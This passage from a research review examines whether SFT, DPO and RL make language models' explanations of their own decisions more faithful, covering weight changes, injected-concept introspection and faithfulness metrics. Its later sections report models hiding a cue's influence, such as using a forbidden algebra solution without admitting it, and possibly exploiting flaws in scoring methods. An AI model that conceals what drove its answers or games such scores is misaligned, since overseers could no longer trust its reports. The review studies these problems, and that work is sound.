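A faithful explanation mentions a hint when it mattered and leaves it out when it did not. A constant push, which adds the same amount to the log-odds of a mention in both cases, can expose a difference between them that the model already represents. Suppose the log-odds are −2 when the hint changed the answer and −6 when it did not, so the model mentions the hint 12% and 0.2% of the time. Adding 4 to both gives log-odds of 2 and −2, or 88% and 12%. An observer can now learn much more from the explanations about whether the hint changed the answer.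 If the log-odds had started equal, a constant push could not have separated them.

### How many weights change?

Reinforcement learning appears to change far fewer weights than imitation. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training and counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. RL and preference methods, including DPO, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while imitation by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left 6% to 15%.

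Training only the changed weights was enough to reproduce the result. When the researchers repeated DPO and updated only those weights, 94% of the final weights matched those from full training, and all of them matched when the tolerance was ten times larger. Average test scores were also slightly higher.

Mukherjee and colleagues traced the difference mainly to the training texts, not the loss. "Familiar" texts here are ones close to what the model already writes, either because it wrote them itself or because it had first trained on the same data:

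| Training | Familiar texts? | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, Zephyr-7B | No | 7.7% |
| DPO, Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 81.4% |
| SFT on the model's selected samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Yes | 91.2% |
| The same in repeated rounds (RAFT++) | Yes | 69.4% |

SFT on familiar texts left most weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar texts changed nearly all of them. GRPO left 68.8% of the weights unchanged without the KL penalty, almost the same as the 69.8% with it.

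Learning rates complicate this conclusion. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) lists the learning rates used to train some of the models in the main comparison. The rate was 0.00002 for the SFT model and between 0.0000005 and 0.000001 for the PPO, GRPO and PRIME models (three forms of RL). If each step moves a weight by about the learning rate, a single SFT step exceeds the tolerance for counting a weight as changed. At the lowest RL rate, a weight would need 20 steps in the same direction to reach that tolerance.

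Rounding adds to the effect. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a format that loses changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). For a weight of 0.002, the limit is about 0.000008, so rounding erases a step of 0.000001 but not one of 0.00002. The paper finds that RL gradients reach nearly all the weights and that the learning rate is the main factor in how many of them visibly change. Developers choose low rates because RL becomes unstable at higher ones.

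*The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounted for the rounding when measuring changes and found that RL alters more weights than Mukherjee and colleagues had reported, but still fewer than SFT. This correction doesn't remove the difference in learning rates. Because the number of changed weights depends on both the training texts and the learning rate, it is weak evidence about what a contrastive loss does.

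It is also a poor guide to how much a model's behavior has changed. Jain and colleagues' wrapper added only a little to what the model does, but the SFT that produces such wrappers may still change almost every weight slightly. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the changes from both RL and SFT concentrate in the middle layers, so location doesn't clearly separate the methods either. Mukherjee and colleagues, by contrast, found changes spread evenly over the layers in the DPO and PRIME models they examined.

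Two training runs that change the same weights may still teach different things. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated DPO with a different random seed, about 60% of the changed weights were the same, compared with 37% expected by chance. Yet *Sparsity Curse* reports that the updates of two RL models are nearly orthogonal at every layer. These findings can both be true because overlap doesn't depend on the sign or size of each change. If one run changes two weights by +1 and +1, and another changes them by +1 and −1, the overlap is complete but the updates are orthogonal.

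The same distinction between number and size resolves an apparent conflict with Raina and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO's weight changes had 99.8% of the maximum rank, meaning that they span nearly every available direction. Rank counts directions regardless of how strongly the changes act along each one. A change with a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.01 in every other has full rank, but it shifts the internal state almost entirely in one direction.

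### Output shifts and forgetting

How far the model's outputs shift is a more useful measure of change. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) links online RL's tendency to forget less with smaller shifts in the output distribution. *SRFT* (2025) compared token probabilities before and after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. RL left most of them nearly unchanged, while SFT produced much larger changes.

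A short calculation shows why learning from a model's own successes can require so little movement. Suppose 25% of a model's answers to a question are right. The smallest shift that makes it always right keeps the right answers in their existing proportions and removes the wrong ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model is then

log(1 / 0.25) = 1.39 nats

Suppose instead that the model learns to give one expert answer every time. If the original model assigned that answer a log-probability of −130, about what Ren and Sutherland measured for preferred replies before training, the trained model's divergence from the original is 130 nats. Most training stops well short of this, but SFT pushes toward it.

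The advantage in this calculation comes from using the model's own samples, not from penalizing bad ones. SFT on a large set of the model's own right answers aims at the same small shift as RL. Admoni and colleagues kept only one explanation per question, which sets a narrower target. This fits the suspicion that their SFT model became less consistent more because of drift than because it lacked bad examples.

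Training that shifts a model's outputs less can still change what happens inside it. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) estimated how much each internal connection contributes when models solve mathematics problems. RL made the connections more active and their patterns of activity more varied. But a model could use more of its network to find an answer without describing its method any better.

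### Noticing an injected concept

The internal experiment closest to explanation tests whether a model can report a change in its own state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a concept-injection test, in which researchers add a vector that represents a concept to the model's internal state and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. To make a vector for "bread", they can record the state when the prompt mentions bread and subtract the average state for unrelated words.

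*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests at which stage of training this ability appears, using OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers published versions from each stage. The original model and the SFT version reported injected thoughts but could not tell real injections from control trials without any. The DPO version was the first to make almost no false reports while still detecting some real injections.

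The researchers then trained the SFT version further in different ways, using the same 5,000 preference pairs. The first column of results is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points. The second is how often the model both noticed an injection and named the concept:

| Further training | Detections minus false alarms | Noticed and named |
|---|---|---|
| None | −11.5 | 1.7% |
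| SFT on chosen replies | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| SFT on chosen replies, with a KL penalty | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| SFT on rejected replies | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| DPO without a reference model | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| A different contrastive loss, with a KL penalty | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO with randomly swapped labels | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| DPO with all labels reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

This experiment separates contrast from other causes better than the one by Admoni and colleagues. SFT and DPO used the same chosen replies and learning rate. Adding a KL penalty to SFT did not help, so unrestrained drift doesn't explain why SFT failed. The type of data mattered little. DPO worked to some extent with pairs from any single subject, including mathematics and code.

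The random labels raised the score from −11.5 to about zero, the score of a model that always answers no. So almost half of DPO's improvement may come from no longer raising false alarms, which doesn't require the model to sense anything. The rest, from about zero to +14.4, required the correct labels and reflects an ability to tell injections from controls. That ability is modest, since the model noticed and named only 7% of the injected concepts.

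The effect also depends on settings. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered DPO's score to −0.3. Applying DPO to the original version of Gemma-3-27B produced a best score of +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's fully trained version.

In Google's version, the researchers found internal features ("gates") that promote the answer "no" by default. Injecting a concept activates many weaker features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates and allow the model to answer "yes". The main gate showed this pattern only weakly in the original model. Post-training therefore seems to have created part of the connection between the internal state and the report, but they did not find out how.

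Imitation can also strengthen the connection if the examples match the model's state. The researchers injected concepts into Gemma and trained it to answer "yes" and name the concept when there was one, and "no" otherwise. They trained only one constant vector, added inside the network. On new concepts, detection rose by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. As in the calculation about hints, adding a constant vector exposed a difference that the model already represented. The paper also cites Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections.

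DPO's advantage over SFT therefore holds for ordinary preference data, in which no example is about injected concepts. When the examples describe the model's actual state, the model can learn to detect injected concepts without seeing bad answers, much as well-placed "I don't know" examples taught a model to abstain in the experiment by Kang and colleagues.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* cautions that such abilities may come from several narrow mechanisms rather than a general capacity for self-observation. Noticing an artificial disturbance is also much simpler than explaining a decision. A model might report that something is unusual without knowing which of its ordinary computations produced its answer.

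### The decision, the explanation or the link

A test by Admoni and colleagues gives a first indication of what DPO changed in the model. They had the original model answer and the trained model only explain. Consistency still rose by 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 when the trained model did both, so most of the gain came from the explanations and not from different decisions.

But the better explanations might not draw on the decision at all. The model could have learned which words in a question usually influence answers and now rely on those words whenever it explains an answer. Its explanations would then match its decisions better on average, without any new link between the two.

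Researchers could test whether a model's explanations depend on its decisions by changing the cause of a decision while leaving the prompt alone. If a model follows a hint in the prompt, they could record its internal state on the same question without the hint, then patch that state into the places where the hint affects the answer. If the model returns to the answer it gives without the hint, the hint is still in the prompt but no longer drives the decision. The model should then stop citing the hint as a reason if its explanations depend on its decisions, but keep citing it if it has only learned to mention hints.

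The studies described here of what SFT, DPO and RL change inside a model did not run this test on a model trained for consistent explanations. Running it on copies of a model trained with each method would show whether any of the methods builds the link. Learning rates and training texts would need the same care as in the comparisons of weights, because a copy that has changed more from the original could pass or fail for that reason alone.

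Counts of how often a model mentions a hint would also have to account for its tendency to deny being influenced. Removing the internal direction associated with refusing requests raised Gemma's detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The model had information about its state that a learned habit kept out of its answers. The same may have been true when the models Cheah and colleagues trained could detect a word's influence but still wrote explanations denying it. If so, better training would only need to stop such a model from suppressing reports of influences it can already detect.

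## Do higher consistency scores mean truer explanations?

Unless researchers set a model's preferences themselves, they have no record of its true reasons to compare with its explanations. They rely instead on consistency scores, which can rise even if the explanations are no truer.

### What the tests measure

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs agree with one another. Most of these tests change the input or the reasoning and check whether the model's answers and explanations still fit together, without examining the computation behind them. A model could produce matching answers and explanations through largely separate computations. The attribution measure that Parcalabescu and Frank proposed comes closer to the model's inner workings, but they call it a consistency measure too.

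They also give the best reply, which is that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. An explanation that conflicts with how the model behaves can't accurately describe its decision. When the conflict is clear, the explanation is a safe negative example for training. An explanation that agrees with the model's behavior may still be false, so SFT on the top-scoring explanations also trains the model to imitate any false ones among them.

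This argument is weaker for attributions. A model might choose "windy" because of the word "sails", then explain its choice partly by ruling out "calm seas", which hardly influenced the choice. The explanation could be accurate even though it draws on different words than the answer did.

The tests also give conflicting results. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests on 11 models. On the same kind of question, Llama-2-7B counted as faithful in 1% of cases under one test and 65% under another. GPT-2's answers rarely change after edits, so it scored 0% on tests where a model passes if damaging its chain of thought changes the answer, and 100% on one where it passes if paraphrasing the chain leaves the answer the same.

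*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) goes further and argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs and that existing tests don't suit their self-explanations. One reason it gives is that a model can produce different answers and explanations for the same input.

Mayne and colleagues found evidence against the claim about access. They compared models' explanations of their own answers with explanations by other models that had given the same answers. A model's own explanations were consistently better for predicting its behavior, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that others lack, although that information could concern its general habits more than the particular decision.

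### Testing the measures on known reasons

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked seven measures of faithfulness on models whose reasons they had controlled. They edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful if the first copy gives it and unfaithful if the second does.

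A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score. The researchers computed

D = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

A measure that gives random scores gets a D of about 0.5. All seven measures often failed to beat a random baseline on two models with seven and nine billion parameters. The seven included the attribution measure of Parcalabescu and Frank, an earlier measure related to Phi-CCT, and the four tests that alter a chain of thought.

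This is a serious warning, but some measures may be better than their scores because the formula counts a tie as a failure. Suppose a pass-or-fail test ties on 60 of 100 pairs and ranks 35 of the other 40 correctly. Its D is only 0.35, although it is usually right when it doesn't tie. Ties may partly explain why Zaman and Srivastava found that measures with continuous scores did better.

Their version of simulatability was also unlikely to tell the two explanations apart. It measures how much an explanation helps another model predict the answer to the same question, and both explanations lead to "no". Follow-up questions could separate them, because someone who reads that Berlin is the capital would expect the model to say yes when asked about Berlin.

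In the main experiments, the edits were false statements placed in the prompt, and the researchers constructed explanations to match them. The results may differ when a model writes its own explanations of what it learned in training.

### Do gains carry over to other measures?

If training makes explanations truer, measures it didn't target should usually improve too. Admoni and colleagues tested this by training models with one attribution method and scoring them with another. Models trained with the gradient-based method improved on that method's scores, but their average rank correlations under LIME changed by between −0.5 and +0.4 points across eight comparisons, rising in four and falling in four. The margin of error was about half a point, so there is no sign of transfer. The researchers report that training with LIME didn't carry over to the gradient-based method either.

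The paper describes the agreement between the two methods' rankings as moderate, but their top choices matched only about 20% of the time, as expected by chance. Their top three explanations overlapped by about 60%, which is also the chance rate, because two random sets of three out of five share 1.8 explanations on average.

A short calculation shows why this prevents transfer. Suppose the scores from two measures have a correlation of r across explanations of the same answer. If the chosen explanations lead the rejected ones by g standard deviations on the first measure, their average lead on the second is about

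r × g

For the best and worst of five explanations, g is about 2.3. If the correlation is 0.5, the best explanation scores on average about 1.2 standard deviations higher than the worst on the second measure. If the correlation is zero, their average scores on that measure are the same, so DPO can't learn anything about it from the pairs.

Sun and colleagues found more transfer, both among their four text-altering tests and between those and the test that alters the model's weights. These counts, which combine SFT and DPO runs, come from their detailed results:

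| Trained on | Scored on | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One text-altering test | The other text-altering tests | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One text-altering test | The weight-altering test | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| The weight-altering test | The text-altering tests | 36 of 48 (75%) |

If training had no effect on the other measures, about half the comparisons would improve. Sun and colleagues conclude that the weight-altering test is the more reliable training target. The table supports this, but the test's advantage over the text-altering tests is only 75% to 67%. Their own count for the weight-altering test is higher, partly because it leaves out an SFT run with Llama-3.1-8B in which all four text-altering scores fell. The weight-altering test is also much slower, taking about 20 minutes per example, compared with 0.04 seconds for the fastest text-altering tests.

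Gains probably carried over here because the same explanation scores best on both the weight-altering test and a text-altering test more often than chance would predict. This happened for 15% to 25% of questions, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance with 40 chains per question.

Some of the transfer may have little to do with faithfulness. A model that reacts more strongly to any change in its reasoning will score higher on three of the text-altering tests and lower on paraphrasing, the reverse of GPT-2's pattern. When Sun and colleagues trained models on the adding-a-mistake test, the paraphrasing score fell in 8 of 12 cases. In ten affected chains they read, the paraphrases generally kept the original meaning, so poor paraphrasing doesn't seem to be the cause. This matters for comparing training methods because DPO's overall lead over SFT in their study comes mainly from higher adding-a-mistake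 scores, whichever measure the models had trained on.

Merging models produced the same pattern. The researchers combined the weight changes from two Llama models, one trained on early answering and the other on filler tokens. The merged model scored 0.376 on early answering, up from 0.121 for the original model, and 0.380 on filler tokens, up from 0.155. Its paraphrasing score, which should be close to zero, was −0.040, compared with −0.022 for the original.

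### When the decision moves

Training a model's explanations can also change its decisions. The table shows how much average rank correlation rose after DPO in tests by Admoni and colleagues, depending on whether the original or the trained model answered the questions. The trained model always wrote the explanations. The questions test commonsense (ECQA) or easy science (ARC-Easy):

| Model, questions and attribution method | Original model answers | Trained model answers |
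|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECQA, LIME | +2.0 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy, LIME | +3.0 | +2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ECQA, gradient-based | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy, gradient-based | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ECQA, LIME | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy, LIME | +0.8 | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ECQA, gradient-based | +0.5 | +5.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Easy, gradient-based | +0.9 | +3.1 |

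When the original model answered, the larger model kept most of its gain in three of the four tests, while the smaller model kept no more than a third. Much of the smaller model's gain therefore depended on changes in which words influenced its answers, even though its accuracy changed by at most about one point.

Such a gain can still mean that the explanations are truer of the trained model, if that model now bases its answers on the words its explanations rely on. But training might instead have made the model respond more strongly to certain words in everything it writes. Its answers and explanations would then have more similar attributions, whatever the explanations said. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases.

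The reasoning can also change to fit the answer. Sun and colleagues used a question about which brake pads would stop a car quickest. Before DPO, Qwen2.5-7B reasoned that dry pads would, but chose wet pads. After DPO, it reasoned that wet pads increase friction because water acts as a bonding agent, and chose wet pads again. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning is false about brakes, but it may be a truer account of the model's answer, since cutting the reasoning short now greatly lowers the probability of that answer. Four of the 15 reasoning chains that improved most on several measures at once ended in wrong answers.

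### Shorter explanations and exploited scores

Cheah and colleagues found that explanations became shorter after RL. This could inflate Phi-CCT, depending on what the model cuts. Suppose 50 inserted words changed the answer and 50 didn't, and the explanations mention 30 of the influential words and 20 of the harmless ones. The correlation between influence and mention is 0.20. If shortening halves the mentions in each group, to 15 and 10, the correlation falls to about 0.12. If it keeps all 30 mentions of influential words and cuts the other 20 to 4, the correlation rises to 0.55. Shortening therefore raises the score only if the model can distinguish, at least roughly, influential words from harmless ones.

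Length also doesn't explain the gains that Sun and colleagues found. Qwen's chains on logic questions averaged 284 tokens before training and between 271 and 324 afterwards, depending on the measure. They were longest after training on filler tokens. Shortening may still have helped in some cases, such as the science questions where DPO condensed repetitive chains.

A model can also raise its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring method. Admoni and colleagues argue that theirs did not, because cosine similarity, which they had not trained on, rose by as much as 92.8%. But this was a rise from 1.1 to 2.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Cosine similarity also uses the same attributions as the rank correlation, so a flaw in the attribution method could raise both. The lack of transfer between LIME and the gradient-based method is at least equally strong evidence that the model did exploit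 such flaws, although the two methods may instead measure different kinds of influence.

There is better evidence against crude exploitation. Admoni and colleagues had three graduate students rate 80 explanations, and average plausibility was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones, so the models had not learned to raise their scores with gibberish. The models that Cheah and colleagues trained didn't copy the prompt either, although just mentioning an insertion was enough to earn the reward.

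### A reward model that reads only the text

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) studied a scoring method that encourages false explanations. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered algebra questions from prompts that contained the solution and an instruction not to use it. In another, it chose a male or female pronoun for a sentence mentioning a profession, with an instruction to avoid stereotypes. A reward model then scored each response from the text alone.

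On the algebra questions, the reward model gave correct answers high scores, but lower ones if they admitted using the solution. The highest-scoring strategy was therefore to use the solution without admitting it. Sampling 16 responses to each question and keeping the one with the highest reward raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6% and lowered the share of responses that admitted using the solution from 2.7% to 1.7%.

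They also ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten responses. To give the reward model some information about the decision, they had Llama answer each question again without the solution or the profession. If the answer changed, they added a sentence to the original response admitting the influence before the reward model scored it. In a stricter version, they added the sentence only if the original answer was the one the cue favored and the new answer was not.

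An explanation counted as unfaithful if the answer followed the cue, the text did not acknowledge it, and the model answered differently without it. The table shows the percentage of unfaithful explanations, based on the majority answer among 16 samples, for two reward models with 27 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Algebra, 27B | Algebra, 8B | Pronouns, 27B | Pronouns, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
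| None | 27.2 | 27.2 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| DPO, reward from text alone | 33.9 | 34.0 | 25.0 | 9.8 |
| DPO, admission added if the answer changed | 35.2 | 33.6 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| DPO, stricter version | 32.5 | 31.6 | 11.7 | 3.9 |

Ordinary DPO increased unfaithful explanations in three of the four cases. The extra information greatly reduced them on the pronoun task but made little difference in algebra, where the rate stayed above its starting point. In a separate test without DPO, adding the admission to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from marking the right responses.

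The method removes the advantage of leaving out an admission but doesn't directly reward honesty. Ferreira and colleagues added the admission whether or not the response already contained one, so both kinds of response lost reward. Part of the improvement on pronouns came from changed decisions, since the profession affected the model's choices about seven or eight points less than under ordinary DPO. The method also requires researchers to know which cue to remove, which is much harder outside a controlled experiment.

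A contrast teaches only what separates the two texts in a pair. In the algebra experiment, about 2.7% of responses admitted using the solution. If admissions were spread evenly, the chance of at least one among ten responses would be

1 − 0.973¹⁰ ≈ 0.24

For about three quarters of the questions, neither text in the pair would mention the solution. The main difference the reward model could learn from was often whether the answer was right, and using the solution is an easy way to get it right. To teach disclosure, a pair needs the same answer in both texts, with the solution's influence disclosed in only one. The rewrites by Hase and Potts come close to this because they keep the answer and change the reasoning. Penalizing unwanted reasoning can hide it without removing it.
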